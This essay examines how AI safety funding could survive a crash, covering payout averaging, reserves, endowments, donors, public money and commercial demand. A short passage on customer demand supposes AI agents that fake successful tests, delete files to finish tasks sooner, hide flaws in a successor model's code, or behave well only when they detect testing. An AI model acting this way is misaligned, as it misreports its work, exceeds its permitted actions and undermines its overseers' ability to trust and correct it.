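Some groups are growing very quickly. Manifund reports that BlueDot Impact went from 6 to 20 people in six months, plans to reach about 50 within a year, and is building a San Francisco campus for more than 200. BlueDot says it has raised $71 million, so it is not short of money, but a campus is harder to give up than a training course. Manifund also reports that the Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. The money does not seem to have materialised, and the announcement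 is no longer on the fund's website.

Large funders can be short of staff while small projects are short of money. Coefficient Giving says staff time is its main constraint on doing more. Meanwhile grantmaking.ai, a new fund at Manifund, received 581 applications for $1 million in funding and supported 33 projects with about $30,000 each. Many of the other applications may have been weak, but that is hard to judge without experienced grantmakers, whom the field lacks. Training more of them during the boom would also help in a slump, when choosing what to save would take more judgement than choosing what to expand.

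### A payout rule that slows the fall

A funder can soften a crash's effect on its giving by changing how it calculates the amount each year. Suppose a foundation gives away 10% of its assets each year. Its assets fall from 100 to 50 and stay there because investment returns replace what it gives away. The foundation could base its giving on its current assets or on their average value over the past three years.

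| Year | Assets | Giving based on current assets | Giving based on a three-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| First year after | 50 | 5 | 8.3 |
| Second year | 50 | 5 | 6.7 |
| Third year | 50 | 5 | 5 |

In the first year after the crash, the average of 100, 100 and 50 is 83.3, so the foundation gives 8.3. If each unit is $1 million and each employee costs $200,000, its grantees can afford about 42 people that year and 33 the next, instead of dropping from 50 to 25 at once. This gives the grantees time to finish experiments, find other donors and shrink partly by not replacing some of the people who leave.

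Under averaging, the foundation gives 5 more over the two years than it would under the other rule. The extra 5 is a tenth of its remaining assets, and spending it leaves less for future grantees unless the assets recover. If they recover after two years, averaging also delays the return to full giving. The total loss in giving is 10 under both rules, but averaging spreads it over four years instead of two.

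The rule also works in a boom. If assets double from 50 to 100, giving rises to 6.7, then 8.3, then 10. Grantees expand more slowly, and the foundation builds up a reserve without having to predict when the boom will end. A funder that expects very powerful AI within three years might reasonably reject the rule because it delays giving.

American law does little to steady giving. Private foundations have to pay out about 5% of their assets a year, so the required amount falls when the assets do. Donor-advised funds, accounts in which donors can claim a tax deduction now and choose charities later, have no minimum. Reich advises donors with these accounts to commit to giving away 10% or 20% a year. Berger is less worried because he understands that the funds already pay out around 20% on average. Reich answers that, despite this average, some accounts sit untouched for decades.

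### Reserves, long grants and endowments

Averaging helps only grantees whose funders adopt it. The table lists other ways to keep research going, who pays for each and when each would fail.

| Arrangement | Who bears the cost | What it can withstand | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating reserves | Donors, and projects that go unfunded today | A short gap with any cause | A slump longer than the reserve |
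| Multi-year grants | The funder, who can't easily change course | A crash that ends before the grant does | A slump at renewal, or a funder who can't pay |
| Endowments | Today's projects | A long loss of interest | A lasting fall in all kinds of investment |
| Donors with unrelated wealth | Organisations that must find and persuade them | A crash limited to AI shares | A recession, or donors who stop believing in the danger |
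| Fixed government budgets | Taxpayers | A market crash during the budget period | New political priorities |
| University posts | Universities and their students | Decades of low interest, for permanent staff | Loss of grants for junior staff and computing |
| Public spending that rises in recessions | Taxpayers, often in later years | A general recession | A crash that leaves the wider economy unharmed |
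| Commercial demand | AI companies and their customers | Donors losing interest | Falling sales, or risks that customers don't notice |

An organisation's runway is the number of months it can operate on its reserves alone. A group with a $5 million annual budget and $2.5 million in reserve has six months if all its income stops. If a crash removes only 30% of its income, the same reserve can fill the gap for 20 months. Growth also shortens runway. A group with twelve months of runway has only four if it triples its budget without adding to its reserve.

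The late grants in American medical research suggest how large a reserve should be. A three-month reserve would have covered only about half of the gaps that Tham and colleagues studied. A six-month reserve would cover more, and would let a manager promise staff that their jobs were safe while a renewal was pending. This matters because people began leaving during gaps that turned out to be short.

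Small groups that can't build their own reserves could share one. Manifund reports that about 40 people can approve fast grants on behalf of the Survival and Flourishing Fund from a combined budget of about $20 million, up from $4 million when the scheme started. That would pay 100 people for a year, or 400 for three months. The scheme was useful after FTX collapsed, but its main donor, Jaan Tallinn, holds cryptocurrency and a stake in Anthropic, so a crash could shrink the fund just as more people applied to it.

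Multi-year grants delay the problem. Redwood Research's grant of more than $70 million should last until about autumn 2028, and Epoch AI's $68 million until about 2029. Both groups could get through a crash in 2027 with little damage. But Coefficient Giving made these grants so that the groups could expand, and Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity. If the slump lasted until renewal, each group would need far more money than it did before the boom to avoid layoffs.

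A long grant for a small core of staff carries less of this risk. Two foundations are covering the basic costs of the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, for its first five years, according to CFG's *Our funding*. CFG raises money for particular programmes separately, so a crash could end some of those programmes without closing the organisation.

A multi-year promise also protects a grantee only if the funder can keep it, as people with unpaid Future Fund grants learned in November 2022. By late September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes but had paid out nearly $200 million, according to reporting that Manifund cites. Grantees waiting for the rest depend on the foundation's ability to raise cash from its OpenAI shares. Paying them in advance would be safer for them but would give the foundation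 less control if a project went badly.

Endowments are the longest-lasting source of funding, but also the most expensive to set up. An organisation that spends 5% of its endowment a year needs $100 million to produce a $5 million budget. To replace all the grants Manifund expects in 2026, the field would need an endowment of $37 billion, about a third of what the Anthropic founders' pledge was worth at the offer price. An endowment also has to hold varied investments to be much use. The OpenAI Foundation has the largest endowment in the field, but almost all of it is in a single company.

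The Future of Life Institute illustrates the benefits and drawbacks of a large endowment. *We need unhobbled donors* complains that the institute reportedly holds several hundred million dollars and paid out only about $30 million in 2025. If it held $300 million, it could continue at that rate for ten years with no new income, which few other AI safety groups could do. But people who expect dangerous AI within five years would think most of the money would be spent too late. An endowment also does not protect any particular programme. In autumn 2026 the institute was not accepting applications for its PhD fellowship while it reconsidered the scheme.

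Endowments are easiest to raise when enthusiasm is high. Fortune's *France tech companies and philanthropies back 400 million foundation* (2025) reports that the French government, technology companies and philanthropies planned to launch a foundation, Current AI, at a summit in Paris with an initial $400 million. The foundation supports public-interest uses of AI rather than safety research as such. A safety foundation of the same size could pay out $20 million a year indefinitely, but its founders would have to raise the money before a crash.

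### Donors outside the AI industry

The Astralis Foundation, which funds AI safety and governance work in Europe and Asia, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. It has well over a dozen donors in several countries, and none dominates. It had raised more than $60 million in 2026 by August, so a fund can grow fairly large without the industry's money.

This policy protects Astralis's independence better than it protects its income. A donor who has never worked for an AI company may still own shares in Nvidia or in an index fund heavily invested in AI. In September 2026 the German technology investor Jan Beckers, whom Astralis quotes on its homepage, pledged €50 million over three to seven years to the GTR AI Safety Fund. Beckers founded the investment firm BIT Capital, so a technology crash, for example, could shrink his fortune even though it doesn't come from an AI laboratory.

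The length of the GTR commitment is flexible. Spread over three years, it comes to nearly €17 million a year, and over seven years, to about €7 million. This flexibility would let the fund make its money last through a slump, but researchers can't count on the higher figure when planning a long project. To know how safe their funding is, grantees would have to ask donors what assets they hold and what they would do if those assets halved in value.

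Independence is still valuable in itself. *We need unhobbled donors* says that METR, the other nonprofit that investigated the breach at Hugging Face, can't take money from the OpenAI Foundation because people would doubt its judgement of OpenAI. Coefficient Giving has partly addressed a similar conflict. In October 2026 it said that when it invests in for-profit AI companies, it will by default give the shares to a malaria charity, so that it has no financial interest in companies its policy grants could affect. Its main donors' other wealth still rises and falls with the technology industry.

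Donors who made their money outside AI are hard to find. *We need unhobbled donors* suggests looking for wealthy people who are becoming worried about AI, but concedes that persuading and advising them could take months or years. Recruiting them would help most if only AI shares crashed. In a wider recession these donors would lose money too, though probably less than someone whose whole fortune was in one AI company.

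### Public money and university posts

A government can keep paying for research through a market crash because a budget usually fixes the amount in advance. The agencies that studied nanotechnology's dangers kept their funding for four years after the boom, though not permanently. Britain's AI Security Institute is the nearest equivalent in AI safety, but its alignment fund, the Alignment Project, also relies on money from other backers, including AI companies. Manifund found no figures for what each backer gave. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how much would be left for a second round if the companies withdrew.

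Short public grants offer less protection than a permanent institute. AI Forge, a programme of DARPA and the National Science Foundation, funds research at American universities on how AI models work internally and how to control them. Its latest round offers about $1.5 million over one year. A laboratory could lose this money and its other grants in the same year, so the date of its next application would matter more than the source of its money.

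University posts survived the AI winter of the late 1980s better than almost anything else in the field, partly because professors also teach. Reich thinks universities could absorb gifts of $100 million or $1 billion fairly quickly. At a 5% payout, a $5 million endowment would provide $250,000 a year for one professorship, and $100 million would fund twenty professorships.

Clara Collier, Asterisk's editor, objects that higher education may already be saturated, since the number of new students is falling. That is a strong argument against founding a university but a weaker one against adding professors to an existing computer science department. The more serious drawback is that an endowed salary doesn't pay for doctoral students, computing time or access to the most capable models, and junior researchers suffered most in the earlier slump. A gift that reserved part of its income for them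 would create fewer professorships but more durable research groups.

Public spending can increase in a recession. In 2009, during the financial crisis, Congress gave the NIH about $10 billion in a stimulus law, and the agency had to commit most of it within two years. Universities could use the money quickly because they already had unfunded proposals and staff who knew the agency's rules. Laboratories that had used the money to hire people then had to compete for ordinary grants again.

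AI safety groups shouldn't count on a similar rescue. A crash confined to AI companies would give a government no reason to stimulate the whole economy. One of the people Chen asked had talked to Anthropic employees who seemed to think that a slowdown in AI would bring the whole economy down. If that happened, stimulus money would be more likely, but governments might spend it on construction or rescuing employers. AI safety researchers at universities would have the best chance of receiving any. A nonprofit that has never handled a federal grant could learn how during the boom, or find a university willing to apply jointly.

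### What customers would pay for

AI companies would keep paying for some safety research in a slump because unreliable products lose customers. A bank that uses AI agents to process loans wants them to follow instructions, keep records confidential and report their failures. An agent that fakes a successful test, or deletes files to finish a task sooner, costs its maker money. A smaller company that can't afford to build the largest models might compete by offering more dependable ones.

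This demand would lead companies to fix only the failures that customers can notice and blame on the product. Suppose an agent books the wrong flight once in a thousand trips. Its users complain, and the company assigns engineers to the problem. Now suppose another model would hide flaws in its successor's code if asked to help build it. No customer of today's product sees that failure, so fixing it wins no sales. Even a company that took the danger seriously would have to weigh this research against making its models cheaper to run, which would bring in money within months.

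Several kinds of research would therefore still need donors or governments:

- Theory about systems much more capable than any on sale.
- Studies of whether models behave well only because they can tell that someone is testing them.
- Outside investigations that might embarrass the company or delay a product.
- Work on laws, treaties and agreements between competing companies.

The boundary can move. Customers who buy agents for months of unsupervised work will care more about hidden motives than customers who buy a chatbot. A law requiring outside testing, or insurers refusing to cover untested systems, would create demand even if customers didn't notice a problem. Tuna thinks companies have very strong commercial reasons to make AI more capable, but no comparable reasons to make sure people deploy it safely.

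The companies' record of paying for outsiders' research supports her. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a fund through their industry body in October 2023. With contributions from philanthropies, it totalled just over $10 million, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The organisation that first managed the money announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The fund has named no new grantees in 2026 and, in Manifund's judgement, seems to be winding down, although its backers are richer than ever. The companies' spending on their own staff could be very different, but they don't publish it.

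Nvidia's offer to British researchers has a much larger stated value. *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company will provide computing time through its own cloud partners and that nobody has yet agreed the details. In a slump, computing time might be cheap for Nvidia to give away, since its partners would have idle chips. But it wouldn't cover researchers' salaries, and a group that had lost its salary money would have nobody to use the chips.

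### What researchers can do beforehand

Researchers can make their arguments less vulnerable to a failed forecast by not tying them to a date. "AI will escape human control by 2028" will be proved wrong by 2029 if it hasn't happened. "Companies should not let an AI system run its own experiments until outsiders have checked that it accepts correction" applies whenever someone builds such a system, and it is a rule an official can act on. Researchers who think the date matters can still publish an estimate, with a range and a probability, and keep it separate from the case for the work.

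Avoiding near dates makes it harder to raise money, because they create urgency. Someone who sincerely expects disaster by 2028 shouldn't hide it in order to look respectable later. But they could state in advance what would change their mind, so that if 2029 arrives without a disaster, they can revise their estimate without losing people's trust.

Grant proposals could make the same distinction by listing which projects would be worth finishing if very capable AI arrived in 2045 and which only make sense for 2030. If expectations fell, the funder could end the 2030 projects first without reconsidering everything at once. Coefficient Giving already divides its staff along similar lines, with one team planning for transformative AI within a few years and the others planning for a range of dates.

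Before a crash, managers could also write down what they would keep if their budget were halved. People under pressure tend to cut everything equally, which can leave every project too small to succeed. A plan made in advance can protect one complete team, including its junior staff. It would be easier to carry out if managers signed short leases, rented computing and hired only once the money was in the bank.

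Theory, experiments on small models, and the upkeep of shared tests and software are the cheapest work to keep going. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports research on AI systems that accept correction. Manifund reports that the fund's first round gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, an average of $16,500 each. A few individual donors could sustain a programme of that size, much as university salaries and borrowed data once sustained neural-network research. It could not replace tests of the most capable systems, which need expensive computing and a company's permission.

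Researchers could keep some of their access to AI models through a slump. They can save copies of models that anyone can download, and these will still run if the maker goes bankrupt. They can also record their methods well enough for strangers to repeat an experiment after the original team has broken up. For models that companies keep private, researchers could ask now for written agreements that guarantee several years of access, while the companies are under pressure to show that outsiders can check their work.
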